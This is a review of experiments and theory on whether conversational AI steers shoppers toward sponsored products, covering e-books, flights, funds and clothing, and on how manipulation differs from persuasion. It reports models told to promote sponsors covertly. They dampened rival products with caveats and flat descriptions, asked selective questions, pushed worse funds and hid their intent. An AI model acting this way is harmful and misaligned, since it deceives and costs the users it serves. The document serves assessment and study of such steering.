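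The two chatbots also differed in who wrote the descriptions. A stricter comparison would have used descriptions that the model wrote without being told to promote anything. This matters less because sponsorship was assigned at random. Ordinary model-written descriptions might make some books sound better than the catalogue does, but they would not systematically favour the sponsored ones. The difference could still matter if, for example, longer descriptions led people to stop reading after the first book.

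The researchers used five models, with about 80 people per model in each chat condition.

| Model | Chat placement | Chat persuasion | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.7% | 47.6% | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.5% | 67.9% | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 25.9% | 64.2% | 38.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.0% | 62.5% | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.0% | 63.7% | 42.7 |

Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between models within any condition after correcting for the number of comparisons. They conclude that the ability to persuade is shared across this generation of models. All five models shifted choices, which supports that conclusion. But each shift in the table has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed large differences between models. GPT-5.2 may have been less persuasive, or less likely to follow the instruction.

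### How many people the selling moved

The 34.4 points are a net figure, like the shift in the headphones example. Here are the two extreme cases that fit the results, per 100 readers.

| What the reader would choose | If the selling put nobody off | If it put off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsored book with or without the selling | 27 | 0 |
| A sponsored book only with the selling | 34 | 61 |
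| A sponsored book only without the selling | 0 | 27 |
| An unsponsored book with or without the selling | 39 | 12 |

In the first case, the selling changed whether 34 people chose a sponsored book, and in the second it did so for 88. So 34.4% is a lower bound on the share of people who switched between sponsored and unsponsored books. This bound is also subject to sampling error, and the 95% interval for the gap, adjusted for all ten comparisons between conditions, runs from about 25 to 43 points. The 34.4% figure also leaves out anyone who switched from one unsponsored book to another, for instance because the model criticised their first choice.

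These results don't identify which people switched. Of those who chose a sponsored book in the persuasion group, at least 56% (34.4 ÷ 61.2) would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one. Allowing for sampling error, a rough calculation puts this minimum between 48% and 63%. That may be enough to act against the chatbot's operator, but it is weak evidence for a single customer's complaint.

### Running down the other four books

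To find out how the models sold books, Salvi and colleagues analysed 1,207 conversations. Some came from two more persuasion groups in a second study in February. In one group, people saw a warning and labels on sponsored books, and in the other, the model was told to hide its intent. Three newer language models checked every book description for 11 sales techniques, and the researchers counted a technique only if all three found it.

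For each conversation, the researchers then calculated how much more often the model used each technique on sponsored books than on the others. The middle column below gives the average difference for the original persuasion group. The last column gives the difference in the chance of choosing a sponsored book between conversations where the model treated all the books alike and those where it used the technique as one-sidedly as possible, with the other techniques held constant.

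| Technique | Use on sponsored books compared with others | Difference in chance of a sponsored choice |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings | 55 points less often | +21 points |
| Flat, minimal description | 42 points less often | +19 points |
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | 65 points more often | +12 points |
| Unverifiable claims about the book's reception | 43 points more often | +4 points, not significant |
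| Popularity as a reason to read | 33 points more often | −3 points, not significant |
| Superlatives and emotional praise | 96 points more often | −8 points, not significant |

The two techniques most closely linked to success made the unsponsored books less attractive. The paper's examples of flat descriptions include "A collection of cosmic horror short stories", which gives readers little reason to want the book. The models also wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about each of the others. Outright false praise was rare, though it was about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books. A test that checks only whether the praise for a sponsored product is true would therefore miss much of what these models did.

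The models praised sponsored books so consistently that hardly any conversations lacked praise and could serve as a comparison, so the result does not show that praise is useless.

It also doesn't show that the caveats caused the choices. The models decided when to use caveats, and the books on offer could have influenced both the caveats and the choices. Suppose a reader asks for a novel about first contact with aliens, and the catalogue has one good match and four loosely related books. If the good match is the sponsored book, the model can truthfully warn that the other four are not quite what the reader wanted. The reader then picks the sponsored book, but might have picked it without the warnings. If the sponsored book is one of the poor matches, the model can truthfully say less against the other books, and the reader is less likely to choose the sponsored one.

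The caveats in this example are also useful information. The researchers count any language that dampens enthusiasm for a book as a caveat, including a comment that a story takes a dystopian angle when the reader asked for something else. The number of caveats therefore does not measure unfairness.

The estimates also depend on which other features the statistical model includes. When Salvi and colleagues added features such as the descriptions' length and how confident they sounded, the figure for caveats fell from 21 to 14 points, and none of the techniques remained significant after correction. Caveats, short descriptions and a flat tone tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

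The model told to hide its intent provides somewhat better evidence, because the researchers assigned that instruction at random. It used the three most successful techniques less one-sidedly and persuaded fewer people. This suggests that the techniques matter as a group, but the instruction changed many things at once and even asked the model to keep all the descriptions about equally long. To test caveats alone, an experimenter would have to use the same five books throughout and randomly tell the model to add caveats, describe the rivals flatly, only praise the sponsored book or do none of these.

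### The book or a dollar

Choosing a free book costs nothing, so people may pick one they hardly want. To check this, the researchers offered participants $1 instead of their book. They then revealed which books were sponsored, explained the purpose of the experiment and let people decide again. (In a pilot, nearly everyone took the money when the offer was $2.)

| Condition | Kept the book at first | Kept it after the explanation | Switched from book to cash | Switched from cash to book |
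|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | 31.8% | 10 people | 5 people |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | 27.0% | 14 people | 1 person |
| Chat persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 26 people | 5 people |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 38.8% | 33.8% | 23 people | 3 people |
| Persuasion with hidden intent | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 people | 3 people |

Before the explanation, no difference between groups was significant after correction. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. If the chatbot had talked people into books they did not want, those people should have taken the dollar more often than the other groups did, but if anything they took it less often. The sample was also large enough to make a big hidden loss in this measure unlikely, since the interval for the difference between chat persuasion and chat placement runs from −2 to +17 points.

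But the $1 offer is a crude measure of how much people valued their books. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of people gave theirs up for a dollar. The test detects a loss only if the person's valuation falls from above $1 to below it. Suppose Maya would have picked a book worth $6 to her, but the chatbot steers her to one worth $2. She loses $4 of value, but would refuse the dollar in either case. Someone steered from a book they value at 80 cents to one they value at 20 cents also loses, but would take the dollar in either case.

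A bigger problem is that people decided whether to keep the book before they had read it, so the test has only the first of Bilgic and Mooney's two ratings. If the sales talk made the average book seem a dollar better and the poorer fit made it a dollar worse, people would keep their books as often as those in the other groups and be disappointed later.

The explanation should have removed some of this effect, since it told people whose praise to distrust. Afterwards, the persuasion group still kept their books at least as often as the placement groups, which is the best evidence that they were really convinced. However, learning that a text was a sales pitch does not tell people what the book is like, and they may have kept their books just to be consistent with their earlier decision.

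The drop of about 5 points is also larger than it sounds, because most people had taken the cash and had no book to give up. Among those who had kept their book, about one in six gave it up in the original persuasion group (26 of roughly 152), compared with one in 13 in the search-page group (10 of 133). As with any test of endorsement after disclosure, people may have done so because they thought less of the book or because they resented the trick. The drop was not clearly larger than in the chat-placement group, since the 2-point difference could easily be chance.

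The drop was just as large in the group that had seen labels and a warning while shopping, which is odd if the explanation worked only by revealing sponsorship. Perhaps these people had not realised how strongly the chatbot was promoting products, or perhaps learning about an experiment on manipulation bothers people even when they already knew some of the facts.

The survey answers do little to show whether people were convinced or the test was weak. People in all groups were about equally confident that their book suited them. On average, they rated their likelihood of reading it within a month above 4 out of 5, yet most of them preferred a dollar to the book. Ratings of the overall experience were the same for both chatbots (4.16 out of 5) and lower for the search page (3.85). A company that monitored only customer satisfaction would not have noticed that one of the chatbots was steering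 people.

### Free books and real purchases

The experiment tested one kind of product in one short session, and participants spent none of their own money. They received the same $2 however carefully they chose, and the researchers asked them not to look the books up online. All this probably made them easier to sway than someone choosing a €300 pair of headphones. Repeated use could make customers easier or harder to sway, since they might trust a chatbot that had recommended good books, or discount its praise after a few bad ones.

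The researchers gave the model unusually blunt instructions to persuade people strongly, and told it that participants had agreed to be deceived. A company might give a milder instruction and see a smaller shift. But a real sponsor could choose whom to target, and a well-matched book should be easier to sell. The researchers' software marked books at random, so the model often had to sell one that suited the reader no better than the others.

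After collecting the data, the researchers found that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid participants the price of the book instead. This could not have affected the choices, because everyone expected to receive a book when they chose. But participants could spend the money on something else, so it is harder to ask them later how they liked what they had picked.

### Two novels and two directions

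*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 528 people in the UK chatted with GPT-4 for up to ten minutes about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. They then said which one they would buy, though nobody bought a book. Half the chatbots had instructions to steer people subtly toward the first novel and half toward the second, without lying. Participants knew that the chatbot represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, but not which ones.

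Steering people toward a novel instead of away from it raised the chance that they chose it by about 36 percentage points. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 34-point gap in the larger study, because it measures the difference between two opposite pushes, whereas the larger study compared a push with none. Werner and colleagues left out a neutral group because they reasoned that its result would always fall between the other two. It probably would, but without that group we can't tell how much of the 36-point difference came from each push.

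Suppose 68% of people choose *Norwegian Wood* when the chatbot promotes it and 32% choose it when the chatbot promotes the other novel. If 50% would choose it after a neutral chat, each promotion shifts choices by 18 points. If 62% would choose it after a neutral chat, promoting *Norwegian Wood* adds 6 points and promoting its rival takes away 30. An assessor with a complaint about one sponsor needs to know the effect of that sponsor's promotion, which a test that compares only the two promotions can't measure.

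The two-novel design makes it easy to see how a model changes its argument to suit the customer. In one published conversation, a reader said they liked fantasy and crime. The model had been told to promote *Norwegian Wood*, a realistic novel. It said that *Kafka on the Shore*, with its talking cats, might be closer to the reader's taste, then suggested that trying something new can be exciting. When the reader asked about *Kafka on the Shore*, the model described the plot and warned that the loose ends might be frustrating. The reader chose *Norwegian Wood*.

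This did not require a false statement. The reader's first message is direct evidence of what they wanted beforehand, and it pointed to the other book. But the reader also said they regularly tried new things, so the model may have helped them find a novel they would enjoy. Another conversation shows that the same argument would not have served the other sponsor. When a reader said they liked thrillers, the model promoting *Kafka on the Shore* simply stressed its suspense.

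The instructions also told the model to begin by asking about people's tastes and then connect the answers to the favoured novel. The questions themselves can steer people. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with a simulated shopping assistant. Suppose the sponsored headphones have excellent battery life and poor sound. An assistant that asks how long the battery should last, but never asks about sound, collects a truthful answer that favours the sponsor. A second system that doesn't know who the sponsor is can then recommend the best match for the recorded answers and still choose badly for the customer. The test shows how this could happen, but it doesn't measure how often it does because it uses no real customers.

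Salvi and colleagues' experiment largely excludes this kind of influence, because the software picked the sponsored book only after the model had searched the catalogue. The model therefore could not steer its first questions toward that book. A chatbot with a permanent sponsor could, so an assessor should save the whole conversation and check the chatbot's questions as well as its product descriptions.

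### Testing the model without customers

An assessor can also test a model without customers, by checking what it recommends when its instructions mention a sponsor. This is much cheaper, and it shows whether the model will recommend the sponsored product at all. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models this way as flight-booking assistants. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsors but did not require it.

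Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well-off and 49% of those who seemed poor. They rarely made false claims about the flights, but some described the sponsored one more favorably or left out prices that made it look bad.

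These percentages measure recommendations, not purchases, so they are not comparable with the 61.2% for books. A traveller who sees both prices may book the cheaper flight whatever the assistant recommends. To estimate the effect on bookings, an assessor would also have to measure how often people follow the recommendations.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test with ten open models and two older OpenAI models, and found that the rates depend heavily on how researchers score the replies. A second language model, the judge, classifies each reply by which flight it recommends. For the same 1,000 replies from the open models, the share classified as recommending the sponsored flight was 47% with one judge, 65% with another and 71% with a third. An early attempt gave a rate of only 4.7% because the judge's output limit was too short for a verdict. An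 assessor should therefore check a sample of the replies by hand.

The model version matters too. Maier and colleagues measured a rate of 45% for GPT-4o, while the original study's figures imply about 71%. They suspect that OpenAI changed the model between the two studies, though their mix of instructions also differed somewhat. Assessors should report the date and exact model version with each test result, and repeat the test after updates.

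It is also unclear how much of these rates is due to the sponsor. When Maier and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it from 10–15% to around 90%. Perhaps the model favours sponsors only when the user seems able to afford it. But the sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so the model might also recommend expensive flights to rich users regardless of sponsorship. Even when instructed to consider only the customer's interests, GPT-4o recommended the expensive flight 26% of the time. Running the same requests without a sponsor, and then with the cheaper flight sponsored, would separate the two explanations.

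The remedy in the paper's title is to ask for a neutral comparison table first. When the user did this, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1%, but the same request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Telling it to pick the cheapest flight, without asking for a table, reduced the rate to 2.4%, so that instruction may explain most of the drop. The instruction works for similar flights that differ mainly in price, but someone looking for a good novel has no such rule to give the model.

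## How to tell whether the new choice was worse

A shift toward sponsored headphones is a loss only if people get less for their money than they otherwise would have. Suppose sales talk moves 30 of 100 customers to the sponsored pair. Allowing for the price, 20 of them get headphones worth €5 more to them than the ones they would have bought, and the other ten get headphones worth €25 less. The gains total €100 and the losses €250, so the sales talk costs the 100 customers an average of €1.50 each. If the ten had lost only €5 each, the same shift would have left customers as a group €50 better off.

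An assessor can't look up what a pair of headphones is worth to each buyer, so researchers have looked for signs of a loss that are easier to observe, such as people choosing an option that experts consider harmful, choosing one that is worse for everybody, or paying more without getting better quality.

### Options that researchers classed as harmful

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) decided in advance which options were bad. Of their 233 participants, 116 worked through three shopping scenarios, and the rest dealt with emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. In each scenario, participants read a request from an imaginary user and rated four options from 1 to 10. They then chatted with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

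In one scenario, the user wanted a fitness tracker that was accurate, had a good battery, worked with an iPhone and cost at most $150.

| Option | Price | Description | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 | 7-day battery, 4.7 stars from 6,500 reviews, works best with Android but can sync with an iPhone | Best choice |
| B | $130 | 10-day battery, pre-order from the maker's website only, no reviews | Non-existent product |
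| C | $160 | 8-day battery, extra health sensors, 4.8 stars from 4,200 reviews | Excessive product |
| D | $120 plus $5 or $10 a month | 7-day battery, main features require a subscription | Dependence-inducing product |

The neutral chatbot had instructions to help the user find the most suitable option. The manipulative one had to steer people away from A. It was told it would earn 100 points if the user ended up preferring B, 50 for C or D, and none for A. A third chatbot had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics to use, such as false urgency and guilt.

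| Result in the shopping scenarios | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Stayed with the best option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Stayed with a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |

Subtracting the neutral chatbot's 28.3% from the 61.4% leaves a shift of 33 percentage points. The list of tactics made no visible difference to how often people switched.

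The paper's abstract gives different figures, 62.3% and 35.8%, which would reduce the effect to 26.5 percentage points. Each participant contributed three cases, making 114 in the manipulative group and 120 in the neutral group, so the abstract's percentages correspond to one more harmful switch in the manipulative group and nine more in the neutral group. The researchers may have reclassified a few cases between drafts, so it's worth checking the latest version before quoting the result.

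"Switched to a harmful option" is also an odd measure, because it includes moves from one harmful option to another. Someone who switched from the unreviewed pre-order to the well-reviewed $160 tracker would count as harmed. A simpler measure is which option people rated highest at the end. The best option had the top rating, alone or tied, in about 48% of cases after the neutral chat and 15% after the manipulative one. This gap is also about 33 points, so the definition doesn't seem to have distorted the result much.

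Part of the gap between the neutral and manipulative chatbots comes from the neutral one being helpful. The average rating of the best option rose from 6.2 to 7.2 after the neutral chat and fell from 6.4 to 5.8 after the manipulative one. The neutral chatbot's help accounts for 1.0 of the 1.6 points between these changes. The gap therefore exaggerates the harm compared with shopping alone, which the experiment didn't test.

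### Who decides what is harmful

Even after the neutral chat, people preferred a harmful option in about half of the cases. The neutral chatbot may have given poor advice, since nobody told it which option was best. But some participants may have had good reasons to disagree with the researchers' labels. For example, the user has an iPhone, and tracker A works best with Android. Tracker C is $10 over the user's budget, but it works smoothly with both and has better sensors, so many people would pay the extra.

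Tracker D is easier to classify because its total cost with the cheaper subscription passes the user's $150 limit in the seventh month. The label for tracker B depends on whether it is a scam or a good product from a new company. Its description fits both, and nobody could check which was true. An assessor who uses this method should therefore write down why each option is harmful, and ideally also have people who don't know the study's purpose classify the options.

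Participants were also judging for an imaginary buyer and spent no money. The researchers reasonably kept the scenarios hypothetical to protect participants, but people might check more carefully before sending their own $130 to an unknown website.

The sample was small, about 40 people per chatbot, and the significance tests treated each person's three answers as independent. These problems probably don't overturn the result, because even if each person had given the same kind of answer all three times, the gap between the neutral and manipulative groups would still be nearly three standard errors.

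### A fund that is worse in every case

An experimenter can avoid arguments about labels by using a dominated option, one that is worse than an available alternative whatever happens. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) uses two investment funds that follow the same index and differ only in their fees. Each fund charges a fixed fee for every purchase and deducts a percentage of the final value.

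Suppose fund A charges €1 per purchase and 4% at the end, while fund B charges €4 per purchase and 1% at the end. Someone who invests x euros a month receives, from each month's payment:

- from A: (x − 1) × 0.96 × growth
- from B: (x − 4) × 0.99 × growth

Growth is the same for both funds, because they follow the same index, so it cancels out of the comparison. Fund A is better if:

(x − 1) × 0.96 > (x − 4) × 0.99

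0.96x − 0.96 > 0.99x − 3.96

3 > 0.03x

x < 100

Below €100 a month, A is better because its purchase fee is lower. Above €100, B's lower percentage matters more.

| Monthly investment | Left after A's fees | Left after B's fees | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €47.04 | €45.54 | A |
| €100 | €95.04 | €95.04 | Neither |
| €200 | €191.04 | €194.04 | B |

These amounts leave out growth. If the market doubles, all of them double, and if it halves, all of them halve, so the better fund stays the same. A cautious investor and a gambler should therefore make the same choice. For any pair of fees, the formula is:

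threshold = (B's purchase fee × (1 − B's percentage) − A's purchase fee × (1 − A's percentage)) ÷ (A's percentage − B's percentage)

In the experiment, A charged 2 units of play money per purchase and 9% at the end, and B charged 6 units and 3%, so the threshold was 66.7 units. Participants first decided how much of their 100 units per period to put into a fund for six periods, with a minimum of 15. They saw the exact fees and chose a fund only after that, so which fund was better for each person was fixed before anyone gave advice. At the end, the researchers converted the play money into real money at 400 units to the pound.

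### Good and bad advice from the same chatbot

Without advice, 63.7% of 300 investors chose the better fund. Another 600 had to send at least one message to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini before choosing. The chatbot had the fees and the amount each person was investing, along with instructions to subtly favour one of the funds, picked at random. It could write at most three short sentences at a time, and investors most often sent just one message.

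| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Self-reported financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose well. That share rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell by 29.3 when it promoted the worse one. Bad advice therefore misled at least 46% of the people who would have chosen well alone (29.3 ÷ 63.7), while good advice corrected at least 65% of those who would have chosen badly (23.6 ÷ 36.3). The harm is larger in percentage points partly because more people would have chosen well than badly without advice.

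The researchers ran the groups on different days and didn't assign people to them at random, and the groups differed somewhat in age, region and other characteristics. Adjusting for these differences changed the two effects only slightly, to a gain of 21.6 points and a loss of 30.2. The researchers did randomize which fund the chatbot promoted, so the most reliable result is the 52.8-point gap between its good and bad advice.

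That gap is also more relevant for a sponsored assistant. When asked neutrally which fund was better, the same model was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so an assistant without a sponsor would almost always have recommended the better fund. If its honest advice were as convincing as the promotion, a sponsor with the worse fund would lower the share of good choices by about 53 percentage points, rather than 29.

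The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. Ordinary participants were clearly less persuasive than the bank's chatbot, by 9.9 points for the better fund and 13.6 for the worse one. The chatbots led financial advisers by 6 points for the better fund and 4 for the worse one, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. Because that comparison also involved only 200 investors, the study is not good evidence that chatbots are more persuasive than financial advisers.

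Telling investors that the chatbot belonged to the bank did not measurably protect them. They learned that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. When the bank's chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% still chose the better one, against 34.4% without the disclosure. The margin of error is about 8 points, so a modest benefit is possible. Investors were not told which fund paid the bonus, which may have made the disclosure easier to ignore.

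### How much money the mistakes cost

The share of people who choose a dominated fund doesn't show how much they lose, because the experiment counts each such choice as one mistake. At the experiment's average growth rate, someone who invested all 100 units would lose about 6 pence by choosing the worse fund, out of an expected £2.54. Someone who invested 67 units would lose less than a tenth of a penny. Someone who invested only 15 would lose about 9 pence, a quarter of what the better fund would have paid.

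Such small stakes make it sensible to follow advice and save the effort of calculating. People might check a real savings plan more carefully, though they might also trust advice more when the decision worries them. Investors chose better when the funds differed more, and were about 0.4 points more likely to choose the better fund for each unit further from the threshold. An assessor should therefore report the average amount lost as well as the number of bad choices.

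Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms could screen for dominated recommendations. If two products offer the same benefits but one always pays less, the firm should not recommend the lower-paying one unless it documents a reason specific to the client. Real funds can be harder to compare because they may also differ in tax treatment or the costs of the platform that sells them.

They also suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could trigger an audit. On a five-point scale, investors rated the chatbot's advice 4.08 on average when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. With hundreds of people per group, this difference is clear. But 3.75 is still a fairly good score, and an operator would need ratings of an honest version of the chatbot to notice that anything was wrong.

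### When a biased adviser still helps

The chatbot's instructions, apart from the name of the fund, were the same whether it helped people or harmed them. Making chatbots less persuasive would therefore prevent some mistakes and leave others uncorrected. Whether people are better off with a persuasive chatbot than without one depends on how often it promotes the better product.

If the recommender promotes the better fund with probability p, the share of good choices changes by 23.6p − 29.3(1 − p) percentage points compared with no advice. The share therefore rises if p is above about 55%. The results are very different between people who invested small amounts and people who invested large amounts.

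| Investors | Good choices without advice | Chatbot promotes the better fund | Chatbot promotes the worse fund | Chatbot helps on average if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 55% |
| Invested 66 units or less | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 21% |
| Invested 67 units or more | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 84% |

Even a chatbot that was wrong most of the time would have helped people who usually chose badly on their own, because they had so much to gain, while people who usually chose well had little to gain and a lot to lose. Doing better than no advice is also a low standard, since an honest assistant would be right almost every time. A fund with high fees may have more money for promotion, in which case sponsors would tend to push the worse product.

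In a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), Joshua Greubel says the people misled by biased advice included some who would otherwise have made excellent decisions. The last row of the table supports this, but these investors may not have been especially skilled. Without advice, about 88% of people who invested large amounts chose fund B, and so did about 72% of those who invested small amounts. Many probably chose it for its lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for large investments and wrong for small ones. It may be easier to talk people out of a rule of thumb than out of a choice they have worked out.

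Financial knowledge seems to have given some protection. Among people whose chatbot promoted the worse fund, each extra correct answer on a four-question finance quiz was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher chance of choosing the better fund, a small difference compared with the chatbot's effect.

### Paying more for the same rating

In an ordinary shop, the most likely harm is that people pay too much. Zac and Gal tested this with 265 people, who each received €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. One group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products within the budget.

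People who used a chatbot spent more, and the increase was largest with the customised version, at over €1 on average. A chatbot told one person looking for a black T-shirt that spending a bit more on better quality "might save you in the long run!" Yet the items people bought with a chatbot had no better Amazon ratings than those they found by searching.

This experiment has an advantage over the fitness-tracker scenarios because people spent money they could have taken home. Whether the extra euro was a loss depends on how well ratings measure quality, and they may not measure it well because buyers often judge a product against its price. Suppose a €7 T-shirt lasts one year and a €12 one lasts two, and both have 4.4 stars because their buyers feel they got what they paid for. The more expensive shirt costs €6 per year of use, so a chatbot that recommends it saves the customer money even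 though the ratings are equal.

The error can also go the other way. Zac and Gal found that chatbots directed people toward established brands, while Amazon's search favours best sellers. If people rate a shirt more highly because of its logo, it could have worse fabric than another shirt with the same rating. Most products also have high ratings, so a better one has little room to stand out, and each group had only about 66 people if the groups were equal in size. The result gives reason to suspect that shoppers lost money, but doesn't prove it.

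An assessor could test this more directly by asking buyers, after they have worn the shirt for a month, the lowest price they would accept for it. Subtracting what they paid gives the size of their gain or loss in euros, which the keep-or-cash test with e-books could not measure.

The ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Gemini had no instructions to sell expensive products, so higher spending is not evidence that a company told its chatbot to upsell. The effect of such an instruction is the difference in spending between the customised ChatGPT and the ordinary one.

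### A correct shortlist and a worse purchase

An assistant can do harm even if its shortlist always includes the best product, as Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) show with a mathematical model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*. In the model, a shop sells two of three competing products. Without AI, customers compare only those two. An AI assistant can see all three, knows exactly how much each customer values quality, and shows each customer the two products that offer them the most value for the price. Sellers set their prices knowing this.

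The harm comes from how people compare products. In the model, customers give full weight to whichever of price and quality differs proportionally more between the two products, and too little weight to the other. In an example with invented prices, a point of quality is worth €10 to Maya, but she counts it as only €6 when price differs more.

| Headphones | Quality | Price before the assistant | True gain before | Price with the assistant | True gain with it |
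|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points | €52 | €48 | €50 | €50 |
| B | 8 points | Not in the shop | – | €36 | €44 |
| C | 4 points | €18 | €22 | €15 | €25 |

The true gain is what the headphones are worth to Maya minus their price. Before the assistant arrives, she compares A with C. A costs 2.9 times as much and has 2.5 times the quality, so price stands out. She counts each point of quality as €6, sees a gain of €8 from A (60 − 52) and €6 from C (24 − 18), and buys A.

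The assistant then correctly shows her A and B, and the price of A has fallen. Price still stands out because A costs 39% more than B for 25% more quality. She now perceives a gain of €10 from A (60 − 50) and €12 from B (48 − 36), so she buys B. Her true gain is €44, €4 less than from her original purchase, because she saves €16 but gives up quality worth €20 to her.

Other customers gain, because they pay less for what they already bought or move up from C to B. Here the shop sells the best and worst of the three products. In that case, Guo and colleagues find that customers gain in total wherever the model has a solution, even if some people in Maya's position lose. An assessor who looks only at average benefit, or who checks whether the assistant ranks products correctly, would miss those losses.

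If an AI agent chose for Maya, it would count quality at its full value and pick A. If prices stayed the same, nobody could end up worse off. But sellers can charge more when quality is given its full weight, so some customers can still end up worse off than without AI.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a simulated market with AI buyers. Buyers with a calculator chose the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for buyers with a disclosure. But once the simulation allowed for sellers' responses, the buyers with the calculator were worse off, with a net gain of about 33 in the simulation's units, compared with 53 for those with the disclosure.

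Neither result shows how often this happens to real shoppers. Guo and colleagues assume a particular way of weighing price and quality, and their assistant knows customers' tastes perfectly, which no real assistant does. But the assistant in their model has no sponsor and makes no sales pitch, so a worse purchase after using an assistant is not by itself evidence of steering.

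## How to tell manipulation from persuasion

Harmful influence isn't always manipulation. Suppose an assistant's text moved 15 in 100 customers to the sponsored headphones, and most of those 15 were worse off for it. A friend with bad taste in headphones could have had the same effect, and nobody would call that manipulation. A benefit doesn't rule out manipulation either, since many people would object to an assistant that tricked them into buying something, even if they ended up liking it.

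Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them only one sensible option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, major revision March 2026) separates the question of which influences count as manipulation from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong. An assessor needs to answer both, because some philosophers use "manipulation" for influence that may be acceptable.

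### Influence that people cannot see

In an especially influential account, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The vulnerabilities include biases most people share, such as anchoring, and personal vulnerabilities, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money.

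One of their examples is a doctor who advertises online. A banner with the doctor's contact details on a health website is harmless. The same details become manipulative if the doctor is a psychiatrist and the ads appear only to people who seem depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst. These readers can't tell why they are seeing the ad at that moment.

This account explains why manipulation feels different from persuasion and coercion. People usually notice those while they are happening, but someone who later discovers they were manipulated feels played. The account also fits the chatbot that sold e-books. Readers saw every word it wrote, but they didn't know that it had instructions to sell one of the five books, so they had no reason to distrust its faint praise for the other four.

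People can sometimes see that they are being manipulated, which is the main problem with defining manipulation as hidden influence. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows the example of a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds the example of Zaire, a marketing expert who starts to see ads for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, but the ads still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

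Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are usually failed attempts to hide a tactic, and hold that manipulation succeeds only when its target is unaware of it. This reply doesn't work well for Zaire, because the ads affected her anyway. Klenk also objects that their view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If a car salesman plays on two customers' pride and only one of them recognizes the tactic, their view implies that he manipulated only the other, although he did the same thing to both. A regulator who accepted this might train customers instead of restricting what the salesman does.

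*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that fails in cases like guilt trips, which can manipulate people openly. This seems the right way for an assessor to use it. Hidden sponsorship is a strong warning sign, but an operator that hides no sponsorship may still be manipulating users.

### Faulty beliefs, attention and feelings

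In 1996 Noggle proposed that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating people means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice.

The ideal for attention explains how someone can manipulate you with only true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes. The crashes happened, but they get far more of your attention than the risk deserves. A chatbot that mentions a weak hinge on every pair of headphones except the sponsored one does something similar.

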